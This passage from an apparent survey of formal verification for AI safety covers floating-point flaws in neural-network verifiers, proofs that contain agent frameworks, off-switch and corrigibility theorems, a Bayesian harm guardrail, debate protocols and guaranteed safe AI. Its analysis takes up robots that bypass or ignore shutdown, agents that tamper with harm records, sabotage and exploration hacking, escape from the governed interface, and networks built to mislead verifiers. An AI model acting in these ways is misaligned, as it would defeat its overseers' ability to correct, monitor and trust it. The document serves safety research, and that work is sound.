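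The competition checks counterexamples more strictly than proofs. When a tool reported a counterexample, the organizers checked it by running the network on it with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. They couldn't check a claim of robustness this way because it covers far too many inputs. One benchmark addresses this by containing only false claims, so any tool that reports a proof of one must have a bug. Some answers weren't meant as proofs. SobolBox, which came last, bases its claims of robustness on sampling, and its developer calls them high-confidence but unsound.

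### Exact numbers and computer arithmetic

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in this format therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first or using 64 bits gives 1. For the same reason, adding up a long list of numbers can give different results on different machines. If a machine divides the work among many processors, the order of addition may also change from one run to the next.

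Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can make a verifier's claim false. They trained two small image classifiers, picked 32 images for each, and adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier MIPVerify could only just claim that the network was robust. They then searched near each adjusted image for one that the network labels differently, which the verifier had ruled out. They repeated the search with five implementations of each network's calculations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

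On one dataset, they succeeded for 25 of the 32 images when the calculation used a fast algorithm, but for only six when it used another algorithm on the same graphics processor (GPU). The algorithm is therefore part of the artifact, but someone who downloads only the network's weights may never learn which one the verifier's claim depends on.

The cases where Jia and Rinard succeeded were borderline, with the original label's score ahead by at most 0.00032 when they began their final search. In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.1, the label is ahead by at least 0.1, while rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are around a ten-millionth. This suggests that if engineers can prove that rounding never changes z by more than E, the label is safe wherever the proved margin is larger than E.

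But someone still has to prove a value for E. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger ε in the hope that it covers the errors, because in some networks the errors are much larger. They recommend that developers of verifiers state which methods of calculation their results cover. They also suggest rounding the network's internal values to fixed steps large enough to remove any differences between machines.

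Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result that the deployed network might produce. They prove that the interval method, with careful rounding, is theoretically sound. It is also practically sound if the verifier adds numbers in the same fixed order and with the same precision as the deployed network. But if the deployed network may add them in any order, its result can fall outside the verifier's bounds for some sums. Finding the order that gives the most extreme result would solve this, but they suspect that no efficient algorithm can find it in general.

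To test real verifiers, researchers made five altered versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, each designed to work normally in some computing environments and give wrong answers in others. Two responded to the precision of the arithmetic and three to the order of addition. One of these, run in PyTorch on a GPU, labeled 0.11% of digits correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

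A practically sound verifier should refuse to certify any of these networks as robust. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations:

- All eight wrongly certified a network that responds to precision.
- All eight correctly refused to certify the easiest of the three networks that respond to order.
- On the second of these, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono gave the right answer. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN did not.
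- All eight wrongly certified the hardest one.

Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the second network to luck, since nothing in the methods guarantees them. The hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments in which they ran it, which makes its result less alarming. A verifier that fails this test can't rule out an order of addition that some computer might use.

The winner of the 2025 competition builds on β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, but its results there weren't necessarily wrong, because the altered networks came from people trying to mislead verifiers. As with proofs in Lean, the risk depends largely on who made the object being checked. A company that verifies its own network and finds wide margins has little to worry about, but a buyer who receives a network from a stranger needs to know that the verifier accounted for the buyer's own hardware and software. Szász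 and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment, such as that it always adds numbers in the same order.

### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

Proofs about the software around a network can avoid these difficulties by assuming nothing about what the network does. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) did this for a framework, the software that passes an AI model's requests to files, tools and other systems. They worked in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI model as a procedure with no body. The verifier can use only the type of the procedure's result, Action, so the proof must hold for every action of that type.

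Their theorem compares two state machines. An abstract one describes how a safe framework may behave, and a concrete one describes how this framework operates. In both, an action a takes the machine from state s to state s′ and produces an event e, such as the reading of a file. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines which steps are acceptable. The theorem has two premises:

- Whatever sequence of actions the abstract machine receives, each of its steps satisfies the abstract policy.
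- The concrete machine refines the abstract one. Their starting states correspond, and every concrete step from corresponding states has a matching abstract step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding new state. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

It follows that every step of the concrete machine satisfies the concrete policy, whatever chooses the actions, be it a helpful AI model, a malicious one or a random-number generator. The proof matches any run of the concrete machine, step by step, to a run of the abstract machine with the same actions. Every step of the abstract run is safe by the first premise, so every step of the concrete run is safe by the second.

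Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small framework that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. The AI model can choose among four types of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and must stop after a set number of steps. The framework turns any other request into an event with no external effect. An automated pipeline of Claude models wrote the specification, the description of the framework and the proof. Dafny then checked the proof for each path through the graph in at most 2.5 seconds.

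The AI model, its training and its prompts are outside the trusted base, which is unusual for a claim about AI safety. The trusted base does include:

- the policy itself
- the rules for matching states and events in the two machines
- the code that turns the AI model's text into an action and hands it to the framework
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler, which produces the Python program that runs
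- the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface.

The proof is closely tied to the running program because Dafny generates that program from verified code. But Moon and Varshney acknowledge that they proved safety for the concrete state machine, not for the running Python. They also tested the compiled program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. Anyone who installs the original PocketFlow instead of the compiled version runs code that the proof doesn't cover.

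Moon and Varshney's proof depends heavily on the assumption about external effects, which they call effect exclusivity. Python programs can ordinarily open files and network connections directly, and the proof doesn't prevent this. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework in a sandbox, which restricts what the whole program can access. They note that engineers audit the usual sandboxes but haven't formally verified them. In several incidents in 2026, isolation that developers had relied on while testing AI agents failed. Those environments hadn't been formally verified either, so the failures don't contradict any theorem.

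Moon and Varshney call their guarantee independent of the AI's capability because the match between the specification and the software doesn't get worse as AI models improve. They are right about the match, but a more capable model may be more likely to find any existing gap between the two. In Ord and colleagues' formula, this would raise the probability of failure if the assumptions don't hold, without changing the probability that they hold.

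If one effect bypasses the interface, events that pass through the interface still satisfy the policy, unless the bypass also lets the agent interfere with the framework. Nobody has proved a bound on the damage that the bypass could do.

The value of the guarantee also depends on how much the policy permits. If an approved tool can run arbitrary commands, a proof that the agent uses only approved tools does little to limit what the agent can do. And the policy can't prevent an agent from deceiving or manipulating people, because that depends on what the agent's words mean. Moon and Varshney leave such properties to other methods.

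### A rule about an empty list

Because AI models had written the specifications, Moon and Varshney put each one through three checks before the final proof:

- Dafny must be able to read it and find no type errors within 30 seconds.
- The proof must fail when the pipeline removes most of its content, since a specification that still holds could be vacuous.
- The proof must fail when an AI model inserts a plausible mistake.

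One specification passed all three and was still partly vacuous. It was for an agent that looks up documents and may read only those on an approved list. The pipeline's starting template had places to record file reads, tool calls and the number of steps, but not documents. In one version of the experiment, the AI model that wrote the specification could see the agent's code. It correctly did not count documents as tool calls, so it left the list of tool calls empty at every step. The safety rule required every tool call on the list to be an approved one, which is always true of an empty list. Dafny accepted the proof, although the rule did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

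The checks missed this problem because they altered the proof file but not the safety rule that contained it. Moon and Varshney propose adding a check that each list in a safety rule can contain something.

In the other version, Moon and Varshney hid the agent's code from the AI model to stop it from simply describing what the program already does. Without the code, the AI model used the template's list of tool calls to stand for documents, and the resulting rule did restrict the agent. Hiding the code helped here, but for a reason they hadn't planned. They ran the pipeline only four times, on two agents, which is too few runs to estimate how often it produces vacuous rules.

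### Structural governance

Alan McCann, of the company Mashin, has published a larger set of proofs about similar software in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*. In his system, an agent's program can only issue 14 types of directive, such as calling a language model or sending a web request. A governance layer makes four checks before carrying out a directive, including whether the program has permission, and takes three more steps afterward, including recording what happened. If a check fails, the program in the mathematical model loops forever and has no further effect on the outside world.

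The main theorem is that every program run through this layer satisfies a safety predicate, which allows external effects only when a flag is true. The flag starts as false, and a governance check sets it to true. McCann also proves that a program that acts without any check violates the predicate, so the predicate isn't vacuous.

The safety predicate is weaker than it sounds. Its flag becomes true whether the check approves or refuses, and nothing ever resets it to false. A program could therefore satisfy the predicate even if it ignored a refusal, or made one check and then any number of unchecked web requests. McCann's governance layer prevents this by checking each directive and stopping after a refusal, and he proves separately that a refused directive has no external effect. This doesn't follow from the main theorem that all programs satisfy the safety predicate, so the separate theorem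 matters just as much.

McCann counts 454 theorems, all checked by the proof assistant Rocq with no gaps. He classifies 30 of these as core results and many of the others as supporting lemmas or checks that no case is missing. Two of the five headline results have only paper proofs. One of these two concludes that no computable function can replace the system's opaque reasoning component, normally a language model, for every task. But language models are computable functions, as McCann writes, so the result shows at most that no computable component, including a language model, can do every such task. It can't show that the system needs a language model.

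McCann relies partly on the random tests described earlier for the link to running code. He translated the Rocq specification by hand into a 148-line reference program and compared its decisions with those of the company's software. The bug this exposed was on the safe side. One permission was missing from a list, so the software refused a command that the specification allowed.

McCann is inconsistent about what these tests compare. In the section about them, he writes that they compare the reference program with the company's running system. In his list of limitations, he writes that they compare the specification with the reference program, "not the BEAM runtime directly" (BEAM is the virtual machine that runs the system). The bug was in the company's own permission list, which suggests that the tests ran at least some of the real software. He also reports that the code that makes governance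 decisions is generated from the Rocq development. That would be a stronger link than testing, but it still requires trust in the code generator, the virtual machine and the connection between them.

McCann also contradicts his own claim that these tests meet seL4's standard of evidence. In his related work section, he calls seL4's testing "an intermediate step toward full verification", which is closer to the seL4 project's account of its proofs.

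Moon and Varshney connect their proof more closely to the program, while McCann's proofs cover a system with more types of action. Both depend on the assumption that an agent can act only through the governed interface. McCann has published his full Rocq development, so outsiders can rebuild and examine it, but Moon and Varshney's paper contains only excerpts from their proof.

The table applies the four tests to these results.

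| Result | Assumptions stated and checkable | Proof reaches the artifact | Specification checked | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness proofs | Partly: usually without the precision and order of the arithmetic | Partly: covers an exact-arithmetic version of the network | Partly: a stable label may still be wrong | Partly: a wide margin absorbs rounding errors if someone has bounded them |
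| Moon and Varshney | Partly: stated, but effect exclusivity is hard to confirm | Partly: Dafny compiles the running program from verified code | Partly: three checks, which missed a vacuous rule | Omitted, apart from advice to add a sandbox |
| *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* | Partly: stated, but the absence of hidden effects is hard to confirm | Partly: through random tests and some generated code | Partly: the main predicate rejects unchecked actions but accepts ignored refusals | Omitted |

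## How do theorems about idealised agents fare?

Moon and Varshney's proof limits what an AI agent can do, whatever it tries to do. Other researchers prove theorems about what an idealised agent would choose. This agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Developers can't build such an agent except for toy problems. They train networks instead, and none of the theorems below comes with a proof that a trained network chooses as the idealised agent does. So for each theorem, we need to know what would have to be true of a trained system for the theorem to apply to it.

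### The off-switch game

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions that remove this reason. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't, although its goal is to do what is best for the human. It has three options:

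- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

Suppose the robot believes U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human is rational, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

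Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

At p = 0.4 this equals 2, and above that the robot does better by bypassing the switch. If the robot assigns probability q to the action being good, with q at least one half, the same calculation gives a threshold of p = 1 − q, so the robot waits only if the human errs less often than the robot would by trusting its own best guess. A robot that is 99% sure of its action won't wait for a human who errs 2% of the time. This incentive to accept correction gets weaker as AI systems get better at predicting what people want.

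The robot's incentive to wait shrinks gradually as the human becomes less rational, instead of vanishing at the first error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved a version of the result for humans who err mainly when little is at stake. They did not think a robot should always wait. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

"The Off-Switch Game" states the limits of its model. The robot makes a single decision, and the human's choice is its only source of information about U. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The paper concludes that agents that are uncertain about their goals are a promising area for research, and it does not claim that anyone has made an AI system safe.

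For the theorem to apply to a trained system, the system would have to be uncertain about what people want, treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence of what they want, and act on its updated beliefs. It would also need a reasonable estimate of how often people err, since its choice depends on that estimate, not the true rate. Engineers can test the theorem's conclusion, that the system accepts shutdown, in particular situations. But these tests don't show whether it accepts shutdown for the reason given in the theorem, so they don't show whether it would do so in other situations.

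### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen when the robot's beliefs are wrong. The off-switch game is a special case of CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning).

In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky path is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. This gives the risky path a value of 2 or 54, so the robot prefers it to both the safe path and shutting down, whatever θ is. An order to shut down can only give the robot information about θ, so the robot ignores it.

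The loss of 50 happens when the sign is wrong and θ is 1, which is 5% of the time. This lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

The robot in this game is uncertain about θ, and it correctly believes that the human is nearly always rational. But it assigns zero probability to the risky path being worse than shutting down, so it has nothing to gain by obeying. Carey points out that the earlier theorems assume the robot draws correct conclusions from what it observes, which a robot with the wrong reward function can't do.

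Programmers could instead force the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe path and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This is worth 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. However, if there is a way around the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help either, because a correctly programmed robot would shut down too. Making it indifferent to shutdown is fragile, since any small benefit from avoiding the button would lead the robot to avoid it.

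Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers could verify rigorously and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. But the robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and this again depends on how the robot makes decisions.

### Later versions of the game

Other researchers have varied the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) discusses how designers have to balance a robot's uncertainty about what an irrational human wants. A robot that is too sure has less reason to allow shutdown, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and isn't useful. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt give four conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily.

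In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate what the human wants. If the human is not fully rational, a robot that is certain will disable the switch. Uncertainty does not always prevent this, though. In the example with +10 and −10, the robot is quite uncertain and still bypasses the switch once p exceeds 0.4. Garber and colleagues found in 2025 that when the human and the robot each see only part of the situation, giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

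### "Provably corrigible" agents

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it. Soares and colleagues set out the usual definition in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when people press its shutdown button, doesn't stop them from pressing it, doesn't press it itself, builds only successors that are also corrigible, and otherwise carries out its task.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent that waits for approval because its utility function rewards waiting. Its utility is a weighted sum of five scores:

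- deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off
- switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works
- truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise
- caution: a penalty of up to 1 for changing what could be achieved afterwards
- the task: between −B and B.

If B is 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy his conditions. Waiting instead of acting raises the first term from −43 to +43, a gain of 86. The agent can then lose at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on caution and 20 on the task, a total of 85, so under the best policy it always waits. Similar comparisons show that it never lies or incurs an avoidable caution penalty.

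Nayebi's agent values waiting above everything else, so it waits even for a human who errs often. This solves a problem with the off-switch game, but the conclusion is now close to the assumption. He also proves that a corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial. Suppose an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A fully corrigible agent then does harm every time. Nayebi rules this out by assuming a vigilant human, who shuts the agent down whenever its action is worse than shutdown on the information available.

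A trained agent would only approximate the five scores, so Nayebi also gives bounds that allow for errors. For a single round,

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned utility, and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. The Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. With the weights above they are 1, 3 and 1, so if both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 12%. Multiplying all the weights by 100 wouldn't help if the individual scores are no more accurate, because it multiplies their errors by 100 too.

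The abstract mentions the mean-squared error of each learned score, but the theorem requires a stronger condition, a limit on the largest error in any possible history. A score that is badly wrong in one history in a million has a tiny mean-squared error, yet an agent that maximizes the score may seek out that history. The theorem also assumes that the agent is nearly optimal by the true scores, but developers can measure only the learned ones.

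The results are much weaker for tasks with several rounds, where each round's rewards count γ times as much as the previous round's. The proof works only if the benefit of behaving well now outweighs anything that could happen later, and Nayebi says in his appendix that suitable weights exist only if γ is below 1/3 at best. His own definitions imply that γ must be below 1/9. The margin for caution can't exceed the fourth weight, α₄. The allowance for later rounds is 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes the first four weights, all at least as large as α₄, so it is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). The margin can exceed this only if γ is below 1/9, and an agent with so low a γ cares very little about anything beyond the current step. For larger values, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards (capping their size) but doesn't prove a theorem about clipped rewards.

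His other multi-round bounds tell us little:

- The bound on the probability of failure is multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. Even with γ = 1/3, this factor is 29,524 for ten rounds.
- A "control meter" runs from 0 to 1 as people lose control of the agent. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96%.
- The guarantee of net benefit requires the agent's worst expected task score to be at least B. No score can exceed B, so the two must be equal, and the formula then permits no error at all.

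Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave. Verifying particular agents might still be possible. He then claims that a verifier can efficiently decide whether an agent has zero probability of misbehaving within a fixed number of steps. But the test in his proof passes any agent whose estimated probability of misbehaving is below 1/4, so it would normally pass an agent that misbehaves in one run in ten.

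Nayebi calls his framework the first implementable one for corrigibility and concludes that only the ordinary machine-learning work of data coverage and generalization remains. His single-round theorem gives some support to that conclusion, but his multi-round theorem doesn't, because better data wouldn't relax its condition on γ.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximizing agent and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". He warns in the abstract that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, and he lists graceful degradation after a successful attack as an open problem.

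### A Bayesian bound on harm

Another approach blocks an agent's dangerous actions without changing the agent itself. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm. This guardrail could serve as the verifier in a "guaranteed safe AI" system.

The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each starts with a prior probability, which the guardrail updates to a posterior as data arrive. Because nobody knows which theory is true, the guardrail takes the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. It selects the plausible theories by ranking them all by posterior and keeping each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.

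Let P(i\*) be the prior of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α < δ · P(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's figure. Because the true theory generates the data, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it also stays above α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory.

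For example, suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and give an action a 0.1%, 1% and 50% probability of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is about 1.2%. If the true theory's prior was 0.2 and we want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.01. The guardrail then keeps all three theories and reports 50%. With α = 0.05 it would drop the third theory and report 1%, but the theorem wouldn't support that figure.

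The bound holds only if the true theory has a prior above zero. If every theory on the list leaves out something important, as the designers of the Castle Bravo test left out a reaction, all of them may wrongly predict that an action is safe. No observation can confirm that the true theory is on the list. The guardrail's designers also need a lower limit on the true theory's prior to choose α. A longer list tends to make each prior smaller and to increase the number of unlikely theories the guardrail must account for.

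Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling game with ten options, in which too large a reward causes an explosion. The rewards depended on ten hidden bits, giving 1,024 possible theories, and the true one was always among them. When α was very small, few explosions occurred, but the guardrail rejected almost every action. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

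The guardrail also has a specification problem. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. An agent that tampers with the records would cause harm that doesn't count under the second theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering itself as a harm, so that with a small enough α the guardrail could block the first attempt.

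They don't claim to have a working safeguard. They list six open problems, including how to compute the posteriors, allow for errors in a network that estimates them, and keep an agent from finding loopholes in the estimates. For the bound to apply to a trained guardrail, the network would have to estimate the posteriors of unlikely theories accurately, since these often determine the result.

### Debate

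People may be unable to judge an advanced AI system's work directly. In a debate, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it, narrowing their disagreement until a person can settle it. A dispute about a large change to a program, for example, might come down to which version of a library is installed. Training then rewards the winner. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate lets a person judge much harder questions than the person could answer alone, but their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

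Realistic debaters face the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But neither of them can find the factor. If Bob has to choose one claim to challenge, he will probably choose a true one and lose.

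*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice still breaks the question into claims, but Bob now only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward is larger the further off it is. If there are ten intervals, Bob can give each claim a one-in-ten chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't gain from his uncertainty.

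They proved that an honest Alice can always secure a certain payoff, and that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice to less, on average, without much more computing power than she has. For an honest Alice to win, two conditions have to hold:

- Provability: she can correctly answer every subquestion that might arise.
- Stability: small errors about the claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

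If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100. When stability fails, the protocol becomes less useful but no less safe, because an honest Alice may lose while a dishonest one still can't win on average.

The conditions are demanding even for shallow arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice is right with probability above 1 − 5ε if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. This result requires each condition to fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600.

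"Correct" here means correct according to a perfect source of human judgment, so the theorem doesn't cover mistakes the judges make. According to the July 2026 version, the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error caused by the way that preprint defined stability. The last three authors found and fixed it.

### From the debate theorem to a safety case

In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where they plan to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their argument has four main claims:

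- Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the debate game.
- With those strategies, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The sketch relies on proofs to show that efficient debaters with these strategies exist and that a debate gives nearly the same answers as an impossibly long process in which people judge every possible argument. Everything else needs other evidence, including the claims that the long process would reach the truth and that arguments in practice are stable. The process might not reach the truth if judges have systematic biases or if a debater uses a word in different senses in different claims. The authors leave the box for stability blank in their diagram.

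The largest gap concerns training. A debater might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding strategies that would earn it a high reward so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to rule this out robustly, though they suggest several methods to try. For the last claim, they restrict the agent to working in an offline data center, which developers reset after a fixed period, such as 12 hours.

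Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. They wrote the sketch before the debate theorem was corrected, but it would have been incomplete even if the proof had contained no errors.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a finished system. This criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which identifies missing research before anyone has built the system and includes measures that continue during deployment.

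### Are such theorems enough?

These theorems arguably do all we should expect of them, because researchers need guidance before there is a system to verify. Some of the results are useful without a link to a real system. Carey's game refutes the general claim that uncertainty about human preferences makes an agent accept shutdown, and the result about signalling gives designers a reason not to build a robot that treats its estimate of people's preferences as certain.

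The theorems also suggest experiments. Researchers could give a system a faulty reward and test whether it still obeys orders to shut down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using Alice's average payoff to tell whether debate training has succeeded, since it falls below a known threshold if she can't support her answers properly. This works only if Bob has also learned to play well, because a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice earn too much.

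The objection is to the word "provable". The proof assumes an agent that already maximizes the right utility function, or nearly does, and getting a trained network to do this is a large part of the alignment problem. But a reader who sees "provably corrigible agents" will probably think of agents that somebody could build, especially when the abstract also mentions today's AI assistants.

The theorems can still be useful to researchers, but they give no reason to trust a particular trained system without evidence that it behaves like the agent in the theorem. The table shows how the main results fare on the four tests.

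| Result | Assumptions stated and checkable | Proof reaches the artifact | Specification checked | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Partly: stated, but a network's beliefs about people are hard to check | No | Partly: waiting is sometimes wrong, as with the toddler | Partly: known for human error, but a wrong reward function can remove the incentive entirely |
| Nayebi | Partly: stated, but nobody can measure the largest error over all histories | No | Partly: he proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm | Partly: useful for one round, very weak for several |
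| Bengio and colleagues | Partly: stated, but nobody can confirm that the true theory is included | No | Partly: recorded harm may differ from actual harm | Partly: more caution as the true theory's prior falls, and no bound at zero |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Partly: stated, but stability and human judgment need experiments | No | Partly: correctness depends on the judges | Partly: unstable arguments lose, but judges' errors have no bound |

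## Could a proof guarantee the safety of an AI system acting in the physical world?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a gatekeeper program that lets an AI system's suggested action through only with evidence, ideally a proof, that the action is safe. Unlike the theorems about idealised agents, this proposal doesn't depend on how the AI system chooses. But the action may be physical, such as steering a car or making a strand of DNA, so the proof has to cover what happens in the world afterwards.

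### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

In the simplest case, let M(a) be the set of outcomes that the world model allows after action a, and let S be the set of acceptable outcomes. Let W(a) be the set of outcomes that could really follow. Then

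M(a) ⊆ S and W(a) ⊆ M(a) ⇒ W(a) ⊆ S

This is Li and colleagues' transfer rule in another form. The verifier proves the abstract guarantee, M(a) ⊆ S. The assumption is W(a) ⊆ M(a), meaning that the model includes everything that can happen. A model that satisfies this assumption is called a sound overapproximation, and it can be vague. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if the specification permits anything below 60.

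The verifier may also prove an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked, but the levels aren't comparable between components.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
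| 1 | Black-box simulator trained on data | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic, with networks representing some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
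| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
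| 9 | | | A proved limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. A formal proof doesn't have to reach level 10, because a short proof checker such as Lean's kernel can check it. The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes estimates that approach a correct upper bound on the probability of harm as the computation runs longer. Ammann concedes that people can't trust such an estimate at any particular moment, because the method may not yet have found a way the system fails.

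The components correspond roughly to three of the four tests:

- The world model puts assumptions in writing, so that outsiders can inspect them and a monitor can compare them with events.
- The safety specification does the same for what people want. Ideally, the public would help decide which risks are acceptable.
- The verifier connects the proof to what runs. If it checks each output just before use, nobody has to verify a network with billions of weights. The machine must still carry out the approved output exactly.

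*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has no separate component for degradation, but it recommends a runtime monitor, a trustworthy backup system, and approval for limited periods. It also gives a formula. Suppose a proof shows that a system meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after a million.

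### Stronger language

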